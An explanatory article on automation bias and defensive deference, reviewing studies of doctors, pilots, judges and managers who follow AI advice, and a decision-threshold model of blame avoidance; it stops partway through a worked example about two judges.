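# Defensive deference and automation bias: two explanations of overreliance on AI

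## What are automation bias and defensive deference?

Many organisations give professionals an AI system's recommendation but leave the final decision to them. Doctors read scans this way, and some judges use a computed risk score when deciding on bail. Professionals overrely on AI when they follow its advice even though their own information, properly weighed with the advice, justified departing from it. Automation bias and defensive deference are two explanations for this. In automation bias, the person gives the advice more weight than it deserves or uses it in place of their own checking. In defensive deference, the person doubts the advice but follows it anyway to reduce the blame or penalty they expect if things go wrong.

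Automation bias and defensive deference can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a radiologist reviews a chest scan on which an AI system has wrongly classified a lung nodule as benign. The nodule has irregular, spiky edges and the patient has smoked for decades, both well-known warning signs. In one version, the radiologist believes the system because it has been right in hundreds of earlier cases. She assumes that it has assessed the edges better than she can, and she discharges the patient without follow-up.

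In the other version, the radiologist thinks the nodule may well be cancer. But her department wants a written justification whenever she departs from the system's recommendation, and a follow-up scan that finds nothing would count as her mistake alone. If she discharges the patient and a tumour turns up later, the file will show that the system also classified the nodule as benign. So she discharges the patient. An auditor would find the same wrong recommendation and the same signature in both versions of the file. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses the nodule and the trusting radiologist as an example, and the worried radiologist is a variation on it.

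### Overreliance and justified reliance

Researchers often define overreliance by whether the advice was wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the typical definition as accepting incorrect output, or delegating a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An experimenter who knows the right answers can easily score whether participants accepted incorrect advice.

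It is a poor standard for judging someone's decision, for reasons that *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) sets out. Nobody can apply it until the outcome is known, and a patient who went to the best doctor in the world but had bad luck did not choose badly. It can also lead to opposite judgments of identical decisions, as when two identical loan applications receive the same AI recommendation but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Similarly, if a person is right 60% of the time and a system is right 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for the person to follow the system when unsure, even if the system turns out to be wrong.

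The paper instead calls reliance appropriate when a person accepts advice from an AI that they can expect to outperform them, and rejects it otherwise. If that expectation depended only on the AI's track record, a person who usually performs worse than the AI would always defer to it. But a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate and goes wrong in snow, and experienced photographers override it there because they know something about the scene that its average accuracy doesn't reflect. An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Following advice that proves wrong is therefore overreliance only if the person had information strong enough to justify an override.

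An example with invented numbers shows how strong the radiologist's evidence must be to justify overriding the system. Suppose that 1 in 100 nodules that the system calls benign is cancer, and that a follow-up scan is worth ordering whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5%. That 5% is the decision threshold, the probability of a bad outcome above which a person chooses the cautious action. If spiky edges and a smoking history occur together 20 times as often among the cancers in this group as among the harmless nodules, the odds of cancer rise from 1:99 to 20:99, or a probability of about 17%, and the radiologist should order the scan. If they occur together only twice as often, the probability is about 2%, and she should follow the system's advice. That is the right decision even if this patient turns out to have cancer.

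Reliance is often justified, because some systems are better than the people they advise. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a test of Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 women in England's public health service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the original first human reader, without raising more false alarms. It also detected a quarter of the interval cancers (those that surface between screening rounds) that the original pair of readers had missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that a Swedish randomised trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. AI support also reduced reading work by 44%. A reader who accepts such a system's result, and sees nothing in the image that contradicts it, is not overrelying.

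Good average performance does not carry over to every clinic, though. O'Hare reports in *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* that when the English researchers ran the system on current cases at 12 London sites, it recalled more women for further tests than the human readers did, even after the team adjusted its settings. Readers at those sites therefore had some reason to double-check the system's recalls.

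People also err by relying on AI too little. Xi and Golden report that in a companion study, 22 readers working in pairs settled the cases that needed arbitration and overruled the AI's correct recall of 93 women who had cancer. Judged by outcomes, all 93 decisions count as under-reliance. By the better standard, this is less clear, because most were hard-to-spot cancers that came to light only later, and the same panels also threw out many of the AI's false alarms. Some of the overrides may have been reasonable given the images the readers had.

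### Automation bias and complacency

The classic research on automation bias comes from aviation. In a 1998 study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Jovchevski and colleagues take this study as their starting point. It sorted the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error means acting on wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an automated checklist names it. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot on autopilot lets the altitude drift, with the altimeter in plain view, because no alert has sounded. The trusting radiologist commits a commission error when she discharges the patient. It would have been an omission error if she had overlooked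 a second nodule that the system left unmarked.

Complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it usually works. It overlaps with automation bias, and a complacent operator is likely to make omission errors. Complacency describes how closely someone watches a system over time, whereas automation bias describes how they respond to a particular piece of advice or to its absence.

Psychologists have explained automation bias in two ways. Skitka and colleagues attributed it to people's habit of saving mental effort, while Parasuraman and Manzey attributed it to overtrust, which means trusting a system more than its abilities warrant. The two explanations are compatible, and both explain the error by what the person notices or believes.

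Jovchevski and colleagues use the term "automation bias" only when someone with the right training could have recognised contrary evidence with proper effort. On this definition, a pilot who follows a wrong instruction that no instrument contradicts does not show automation bias, and neither does an operator whose workload leaves no time to check. They apply this condition to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to produce lists of targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved targets after as little as a few seconds each. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify a target, they argue, the deaths that followed from errors came from wrongful use of the system and not from automation bias. People can therefore approve bad advice for reasons other than automation bias and defensive deference.

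### Defensive deference

Defensive deference concerns incentives, whereas automation bias concerns belief and attention. A person defers defensively because following a recommendation protects them from blame, or because they expect it to. In the nodule example, the trusting radiologist keeps the right threshold for ordering a scan, 5%, but puts the probability of cancer at 1% or 2% when it is 17%. The worried radiologist gets the probability right. But she would be blamed more for a needless scan ordered against the system's advice than for one ordered with its support, so she will go against the advice and order one only if the chance of cancer is well above 17%.

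McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built an economic model on this idea. Advice usually counts as information that shifts beliefs, but in their model it can also shift preferences. A judge may think a defendant poses little risk and still jail him, because the algorithm recommended jail and a crime committed after release would bring repercussions. This is an example of recommendation dependence, in which a system's recommendation changes how bad an error feels to the decision-maker. Besides fear of blame, McLaughlin and Spiess derive it from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Once the recommended action becomes the reference point, a bad result after departing from it may hurt more even if nobody else finds out. Defensive deference is the part of recommendation dependence that comes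 from expected blame or penalties.

There are signs that professionals feel this pull. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not find risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because they lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. They also cite NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Physicians who prescribe outside its recommendations may be flagged as overprescribers and, in the worst case, lose their licence. They distinguish both cases from automation bias because the pressure comes from institutions and does not depend on anyone trusting the system. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one doctor predicted that "a patient will sue me for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested".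 These examples are evidence that professionals have a motive to defer, but they do not show that professionals follow recommendations they think are wrong.

### Weak and strong automation bias

A radiologist who believes the system is harder to distinguish from one who does not once the believer has also seen the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when a person acts on the system's output, or on the absence of one, without consulting available evidence against it, as when a radiologist never looks closely at the edges of the nodule. They consider this close to complacency and, where lives are at stake, a kind of negligence. They call the bias strong when the person has considered the contrary evidence and sets it aside, as when the radiologist sees the spikes, knows what they usually mean, and concludes that the system must know better. They treat this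 form as epistemic deference, which means taking another agent's judgment as more authoritative than one's own simply because of where it comes from.

Their main example of the strong form is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with a contrary one from the AI. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. The latter cases, about 7% of all assisted estimates, count as automation bias.

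A reviewer of the paper objected that the experts may just have been unsure of themselves, in which case deferring to a good system was rational. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that a person's self-confidence does not determine whether their trust fits the system's abilities. They imagine a loan officer who judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy, though without much confidence. The AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its training data contain too few people with this kind of income, but he defers to it anyway because it has generally served him well. His deference looks like bias because he has a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. The pathology figures show no such reason. The experts made 29 good switches and 38 bad ones, and they may not have been able to tell which were which, so the objection still has some force in their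 case.

The paper also cites a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, which is better evidence that the strong form exists. Some participants had judged for themselves that another player was very likely to refuse to cooperate. Only 6% of them cooperated with that player without advice, but 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice attributed to an expert had no significant effect.

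Strong automation bias and defensive deference look the same to an observer. In both, a person follows the system's advice despite having contrary evidence, which she may even have written down. The difference is whether she believes the advice when she follows it. The radiologist who trusts the system would give the same answer in an anonymous quiz, while the one who defers out of worry would answer differently.

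Studies that score only the answers cannot distinguish automation bias from defensive deference. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast-imaging cases in text form, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either sound or deliberately wrong. Residents early in their training chose the right next step 77.3% of the time with sound estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. Their accuracy in classifying the lesions fell less, from 57.3% to 38.7%. The study labelled any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. That label is probably right here, since the residents answered anonymously about fictional patients and had little to fear, though habits from a supervised ward could still have played a part. But the same answers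 would have received the same label in a hospital that audits every disagreement with the AI, where residents might have deferred to protect themselves.

### Why the cause matters

The right remedy depends on the cause. Training that shows the trusting radiologist where the system tends to fail may change her decision. The worried radiologist already knows that the system has probably failed, so the remedy for her is to change what happens after she disagrees with it. Some measures may help with one problem and worsen the other. Outcome accountability, having to answer for how a decision turned out, could make a careless radiologist check more but make a frightened one defer even more to protect herself. Process accountability, having to answer for how one made the decision, may work differently.

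Overreliance also matters more when many people use the same system. Two radiologists who read a scan independently tend to miss different things, which is why a second reading is useful. If both follow the same AI system, its mistakes go uncorrected, as they do for every other pair of readers who follow it. McLaughlin and Spiess cite work by Fügener and colleagues, which found that following AI too closely can reduce the diversity of opinions in a group and make its decisions worse. When the deference is defensive, some of those readers noticed the error, but their files record only agreement, so the people who maintain the system can't learn from what they noticed.

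## How does automation bias lead people to accept wrong advice?

Automation bias can begin before a person has compared the system's advice with anything else. A radiologist with forty scans left to read may never look closely at the edges of a nodule that the system classifies as benign. If she does look, knowing the system's answer may affect what she sees.

### Attention and effort

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both come from the way people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks at once. Suppose an operator steers by hand while an automated system watches the engine. If she neglects the steering, she sees the result within seconds, but neglecting the engine display usually has no consequences because the system is usually right. She therefore gives more attention to the steering and checks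 the display less over time, so she is looking elsewhere when the system misses a fault. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it.

They explained commission errors in a similar way. A person may check a recommendation against only some of the evidence, or look at all of the evidence without paying enough attention to take it in.

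People with only one task also accept wrong advice, especially if it is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that users defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. A person can compare an alarm with a gauge in seconds, but a doctor may have to reread the patient's whole record to check a suggested diagnosis.

Checking a system's advice is more useful the more often the system is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check takes a worker one point of effort and always reveals an error, and that she loses ten points if she acts on wrong advice. If the system is wrong 18% of the time, a check saves her 1.8 points on average, which is worth the effort, but if it is wrong 6% of the time, a check saves only 0.6 points, which is not. A reliable system therefore gives people a reason to check less, which is sensible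 when errors do little harm. It becomes automation bias when they keep skipping checks even though a mistake would be far worse than the effort of checking, as with a possible cancer.

In experiments, people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026). Someone who has recently noticed a system's mistake has a reason to keep checking its advice.

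Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up this kind of trust in a mammography experiment that Sánchez describes. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. No group saw wrong suggestions from the start, so the experiment does not show how much the early correct ones contributed to the radiologists' errors.

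### Anchoring

Advice can also affect the judgment itself. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees, even when one knows enough to move away from it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured anchoring in the tumour-cell experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite. The experts judged 20 images unaided, then judged them again two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. They worked under time pressure on half of the images.

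A simple formula expresses how far advice moves someone. If *I* is the person's own first estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then

*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*,

where *w* is the weight of the advice. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Take a pathologist who first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. She has given the advice a weight of 0.5. She has also crossed the 25% that a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing, which was the line that Rosbach and colleagues used to score an estimate as right or wrong. If 20% was correct, a moderate shift has turned a right answer into a wrong one.

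The AI's figure influenced the experts' final estimates almost as much as their own earlier estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. This does not by itself show a bias, because giving advice about half the weight is reasonable when it is independent of one's own estimate and about as good. The AI also improved the experts' accuracy overall. The 7% of assisted estimates that went from right to wrong are better evidence of harm. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it left the estimates further from the truth. No group did the task twice without the AI, so some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between two readings of a difficult image.

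Experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI, as did those who had felt surer of their unaided estimates. Those who felt surer of their assisted estimates relied on it more. An expert's confidence after seeing the AI's figure may therefore come partly from the AI.

If advice anchors people, they should defer to it more when they see it before forming their own view. Xu and colleagues tested an AI dermatology tool on nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Xu's department at Columbia University, reports that people deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. Physicians did too, and they deferred particularly strongly when the suggestion came with a written explanation.

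### Skitka's flight experiment

People also miss things without automation, so an experiment on omission errors needs a comparison group that does the same job unaided. Skitka describes such an experiment with 80 students in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. Each student completed eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the correct button.

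Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. When she asked afterwards, they all remembered that the gauges and the map were accurate.

The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Of those six, students who had the aid missed 2.44 on average, while students who had never had one missed 0.18. Both groups had the same instruments and neither received a prompt, so the aid had made people less watchful. On six other occasions, the aid gave a direction that the instruments contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these directions on average, and almost a quarter followed all six.

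Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall (88.67 of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it), because it helped with the many events it announced correctly. An organisation that looked only at total performance would have had good reason to introduce the aid.

The results only partly fit the attention account. If the students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, those with the aid should have steered better. Skitka found no significant difference in steering, and the two groups reported the same effort and difficulty. The students with the aid may simply have watched less.

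Overtrust is not a full explanation either. The aid announced 94% of events and gave correct directions 94% of the time, but the students on average underrated it, putting both figures at about 81 or 82%. Besides, anyone who believes that a gauge is always right has no reason to follow the aid against it, even if the aid is 99% accurate. The students most likely pressed the button without looking at the gauge. In the example with invented numbers, a failure rate of 18% made checking worthwhile and one of 6% did not, so the students' own estimates gave them more reason to check than the true rate did. But pressing the wrong button had little consequence for them, so even a glance at the gauge may not have seemed worth the effort.

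Students who reported on a questionnaire that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Those who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate also made more of these errors (0.59). Students who thought that the aid often gave wrong directions followed fewer of them (−0.44), although Skitka's summary of this result reverses the relationship in her figures. Belief in the aid may therefore help to explain why some students made more errors than others, even though the group as a whole underrated it. However, these correlations come from 39 students who answered after the flights, and some who had followed the aid may have described that as off-loading responsibility only in hindsight.

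"Off-loading responsibility" could also mean more than one thing. A student might agree that she had done so because she had left the watching to the aid, which is complacency, or because she felt that any miss would be the aid's fault. The second reason is closer to cover, the protection from blame that a person gets, or expects to get, by following a recommendation. Skitka took the answers to be about who did the monitoring, which is the more natural reading for a laboratory task with nobody to blame. The same answer from a hospital doctor would be harder to interpret.

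### Do people overlook contrary evidence or discount it?

The students who followed wrong directions may never have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked, seen the contradiction and given it too little weight. Skitka ran three scenario studies to find out which was more likely. In each, she described the contrary evidence to the participants and checked that they had understood it, so nobody could overlook it.

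In the first, 70 students imagined piloting a twin-engine aircraft. In the story, they hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends shutting it down, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this story. Skitka varied how reliable the computer and the gauges were and how far away the nearest airport was. She scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group favoured neither. They mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Some students leaned towards the computer, but about as many leaned towards the gauges.

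In the other two scenarios, a car engine or a nuclear reactor core might be overheating. The averages were again close to zero, at −0.01 for 69 students and 0.04 for 61. Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors fail to look for contrary evidence but do not discount it once they have it. In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, this is weak automation bias.

The car and reactor scenarios suggested another cause of commission errors. In each, one source called for action while the other showed nothing wrong, and the students tended to follow whichever called for action. In the reactor scenario, their average score was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. In the flight experiment, the aid's wrong directions usually told students to do something that the gauges gave no reason to do. Some of the 3.92 errors may therefore reflect a readiness to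 act, regardless of the source.

Skitka regarded this readiness as a bias too, but it may partly have been good sense. A shutdown cuts off electricity for some hours, whereas failing to shut down an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. Someone who weighs those harms should have a low decision threshold and act even on a fairly unreliable alarm. The students favoured a shutdown more strongly when the story mentioned a danger to public health, which is consistent with this reasoning.

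The scenarios also made it unusually easy to weigh the computer against the gauges. Skitka gave the students a reliability percentage for each, and they only had to see which was higher. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI has no such percentage for her own reading of the scan. People may treat a gauge of known reliability fairly and still give their own judgment too little weight, as participants seem to have done in the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues.

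### Doctors and wrong advice from current AI

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested their system CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources. The 46 participants, all physicians working in dermatology, answered 16 questions each. They committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, then judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors, so the wrong answers were CORA's own mistakes. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

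In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. The physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of them. They switched in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported CORA's answer, but in only 2 of the other 25. They had formed a view and examined the evidence, so a failure to check it cannot fully explain why they switched.

It is less clear whether these 15 switches count as automation bias. Chanda and colleagues' figures also include 121 cases in which the physician was wrong and CORA had a right answer that seemed to have support. With the 23 included, CORA was right in 84% of such disagreements. A physician who switches in these cases is usually right to do so, and by the standard of justified reliance the 15 bad switches may mostly have been bad luck. They would be overreliance if a careful reader could have seen that the source did not support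 the answer. When no source seemed to support CORA, the physicians may have been too stubborn. CORA was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements, and they took its advice in only 17 of the 50.

Other researchers have planted errors in AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

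Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages cover all six patients, but the second group received flawed advice on only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the patients with flawed advice was about twice as large as the average.

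Some of the gap, though, reflects the help that the comparison group got from good advice. A physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have lacked that help, and no group worked without advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, does not separate this effect from automation bias, because it tested a remedy and showed the planted errors to everyone.

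*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares the treatment decisions of 259 clinicians in nine US states with and without AI predictions. The clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time on their own, and significantly less often when given inaccurate predictions. With those predictions, they treated more patients who did not need treatment and failed to treat more who did.

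Inexperienced people are the most vulnerable. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology study, explanations from a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. According to Columbia DBMI, Xu's interpretation is that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices may treat it as part of the evidence. Experience doesn't protect people completely, as the very experienced readers in the mammography experiment showed.

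Wrong advice can mislead people even when they don't think it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy under either label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice. The label did matter in Klingbeil and colleagues' trust game, so how much the source matters seems to depend on the task.

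### West Point cadets and the public

Soldiers who use AI to identify targets might be especially prone to automation bias, because they have to decide quickly. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. To match the cadets, they included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In some rounds they received no suggestion. In the others, an AI or a human analyst then gave them a suggestion, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

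To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to determine the answer. The cadets switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are out of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. In rounds with a wrong suggestion, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it.

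Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably misleading, because only about half of the rounds contained correct advice, and people would have had to reject nearly all of it. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the person switched answers, so the 45% seems to include many people whose first answer was already right.

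They suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more careful. The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested source as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two, which supports this explanation. But the groups differed in other ways. The cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, against 52% for the public, and they knew more about AI. They also took part in 2025, whereas the public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The adjustment could allow for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but it could not separate the effect of West Point from that of three more years of public experience with AI. The experiment also did not measure omission errors, because participants who received no suggestion had no chance to revise their answers.

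### What the participants had at stake

Participants in these experiments had very little to gain or lose from their answers. Skitka's students received course credit for taking part. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for completing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. The physicians in the ChatGPT-4o trial diagnosed fictional patients, and those who used CORA answered questions from medical question sets. Some participants may have wanted to look competent, but none of the researchers describe a penalty for a wrong answer or a requirement to justify overriding the advice.

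Fear of blame is therefore unlikely to explain the errors, and the experiments are good evidence that people follow wrong advice even without that fear. But they are a poor guide to how often automation bias occurs in hospitals, where a mistake can injure someone. Experiments that hold participants accountable for their decisions come closer to those conditions.

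## When does it pay to follow advice one doubts?

Outside the laboratory, many professionals have to answer for decisions that go wrong. If they expect more blame for some mistakes than for others, they may be better off choosing an option they think is worse but would be blamed less for. Doctors and managers did this long before AI could advise them.

### Defensive decisions before AI

The best-known example is defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from complaints and lawsuits. In *Defensive Medicine in Israel*, a national survey of specialists in eight fields, 60% of doctors reported practising it routinely. The figure was 93% among 824 specialists in high-risk fields in Pennsylvania, where the malpractice climate was volatile. Researchers often quote that figure for American doctors in general, but it is probably too high for them.

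Doctors say they act defensively both to protect themselves and out of concern for patients. In *The influence of fears of perceived legal consequences on general practitioners' practice*, a German survey, 38% of general practitioners said they often acted defensively to cover themselves legally, and 35% said they often did so because they worried about overlooking a serious illness. A doctor who orders a scan out of worry for the patient may simply have a low decision threshold.

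In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) found firmer evidence in the US military health system. Active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent care at military hospitals, but family members treated there can, as can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. When some base hospitals closed, patients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health, so the study could compare similar patients who could and could not sue. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors had apparently been providing some care to protect themselves. The effect is smaller than the surveys might suggest, but many doctors can practise defensive medicine even if it is only a small part of their work.

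*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame than getting credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore leave hard decisions to others, look for scapegoats or join whichever side is winning. The same imbalance could discourage officials from overriding recommendations. Everyone can see the result when an override goes badly, but an official who correctly overrides a recommendation may get little credit because people rarely learn what would have happened otherwise.

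Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked 950 managers in a German public administration how often they made defensive decisions, meaning that they chose an option that protected themselves over the one they thought best for the organisation. On average, they said that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Four in five reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half of the ten were defensive. These figures may be too low, since people dislike admitting to such decisions even in an anonymous survey.

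One common defensive decision is to hire consultants after making up one's mind, to have someone else to blame if the plan fails. An AI recommendation could serve the same purpose for less money. But most of the examples managers gave in the survey were about other things. About a third concerned avoiding conflict, as when one manager kept a senior colleague he expected to harm the team. Another fifth concerned pressure from superiors, and few managers worried about legal consequences. The survey therefore measures self-protection in general, and fear of blame is only part of that.

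Managers reported making more defensive decisions if their team reacted to failure by looking for someone to blame. That is only a correlation, but *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 315 managers, who decided more defensively in scenarios where team members could not safely admit mistakes and the leader also seemed inauthentic.

Defensive decisions can be risky. Artinger and colleagues give the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis who bought assets they thought were overvalued, because everyone else was buying them. The safest choice for a decision-maker depends on what other people are doing or recommending, and an AI system's recommendation can change it.

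### A risk score in the record

The legal scholar Harry Surden made this argument about judges in 2021, and Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy quote it at length in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score. The defendant then commits a crime, and critics see from the record that the judge overrode a seemingly precise prediction. If she follows the score instead, she "can always point to the numerical risk score as a justification for her decision".

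The argument depends on there being a record. A judge who releases the same defendant without a score has made a judgment call that critics can attack only in hindsight, whereas a score lets them point to a warning she received beforehand. Surden also points out that a number can look more exact than it is, which would make ignoring it seem more reckless.

Ozer and colleagues mention a similar case, reported in *The New Yorker*. A school therapist said he would be unlikely to go against an AI system's warning that a student might be suicidal, because he could be liable if he was wrong. The therapist and Surden's judge have a reason to defer as long as they expect to be blamed, whether or not others would actually blame them.

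### McLaughlin and Spiess's model

McLaughlin and Spiess put this incentive into a formula. In their model, a person chooses between a cautious action, such as detaining a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing him. Let *c*<sub>I</sub> be the cost of needless caution, *c*<sub>II</sub> the cost of a risk that ends in harm, and *p* the probability of a bad outcome. The cautious action costs (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>I</sub> on average, and the risky one costs *pc*<sub>II</sub>. The two are equal when *p* reaches the decision threshold

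*p*\* = *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub>).

Suppose now that an algorithm recommends caution and that the person expects an extra penalty, *D*, if she takes the risk anyway and it ends in harm. The risky action then costs her *p*(*c*<sub>II</sub> + *D*) on average, and her threshold falls to

*c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + *D*).

She now chooses caution in some cases where she would otherwise have taken the risk. But the penalty affects only her. A crime does the same harm to its victim whatever the algorithm recommended, so from society's point of view the threshold should have stayed where it was.

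In the mirror case, the algorithm recommends the risky action, and the person expects an extra penalty, *E*, if she is cautious anyway and the caution proves needless. Her threshold then rises to

(*c*<sub>I</sub> + *E*) / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + *E*).

The worried radiologist is in this position. Her proper threshold of 5% means that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless scan. If she expects an extra penalty for ordering a needless scan against the system's advice, and that penalty is about three times as bad as the needless scan itself, her threshold rises above her 17% estimate of the chance of cancer, so she discharges the patient.

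McLaughlin and Spiess expect the penalty for needless caution to be the smaller of the two in most institutions. An insurer may complain about an unnecessary test, but the doctor is unlikely to face a lawsuit over it. Nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble, or whether a rejected job applicant would have done well. If they are right, defensive deference will mostly make people too cautious, and it will be strongest when the algorithm recommends caution. The worried radiologist faces pressure in the other direction only because her department tracks needless scans.

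### Two judges who make the same mistake

An example with invented numbers shows how overtrust and fear of blame can lead to the same decision. Suppose that detaining a harmless defendant does 1 unit of harm and releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime does 4. A judge should then detain only defendants whose risk of committing a crime if released is above a threshold of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

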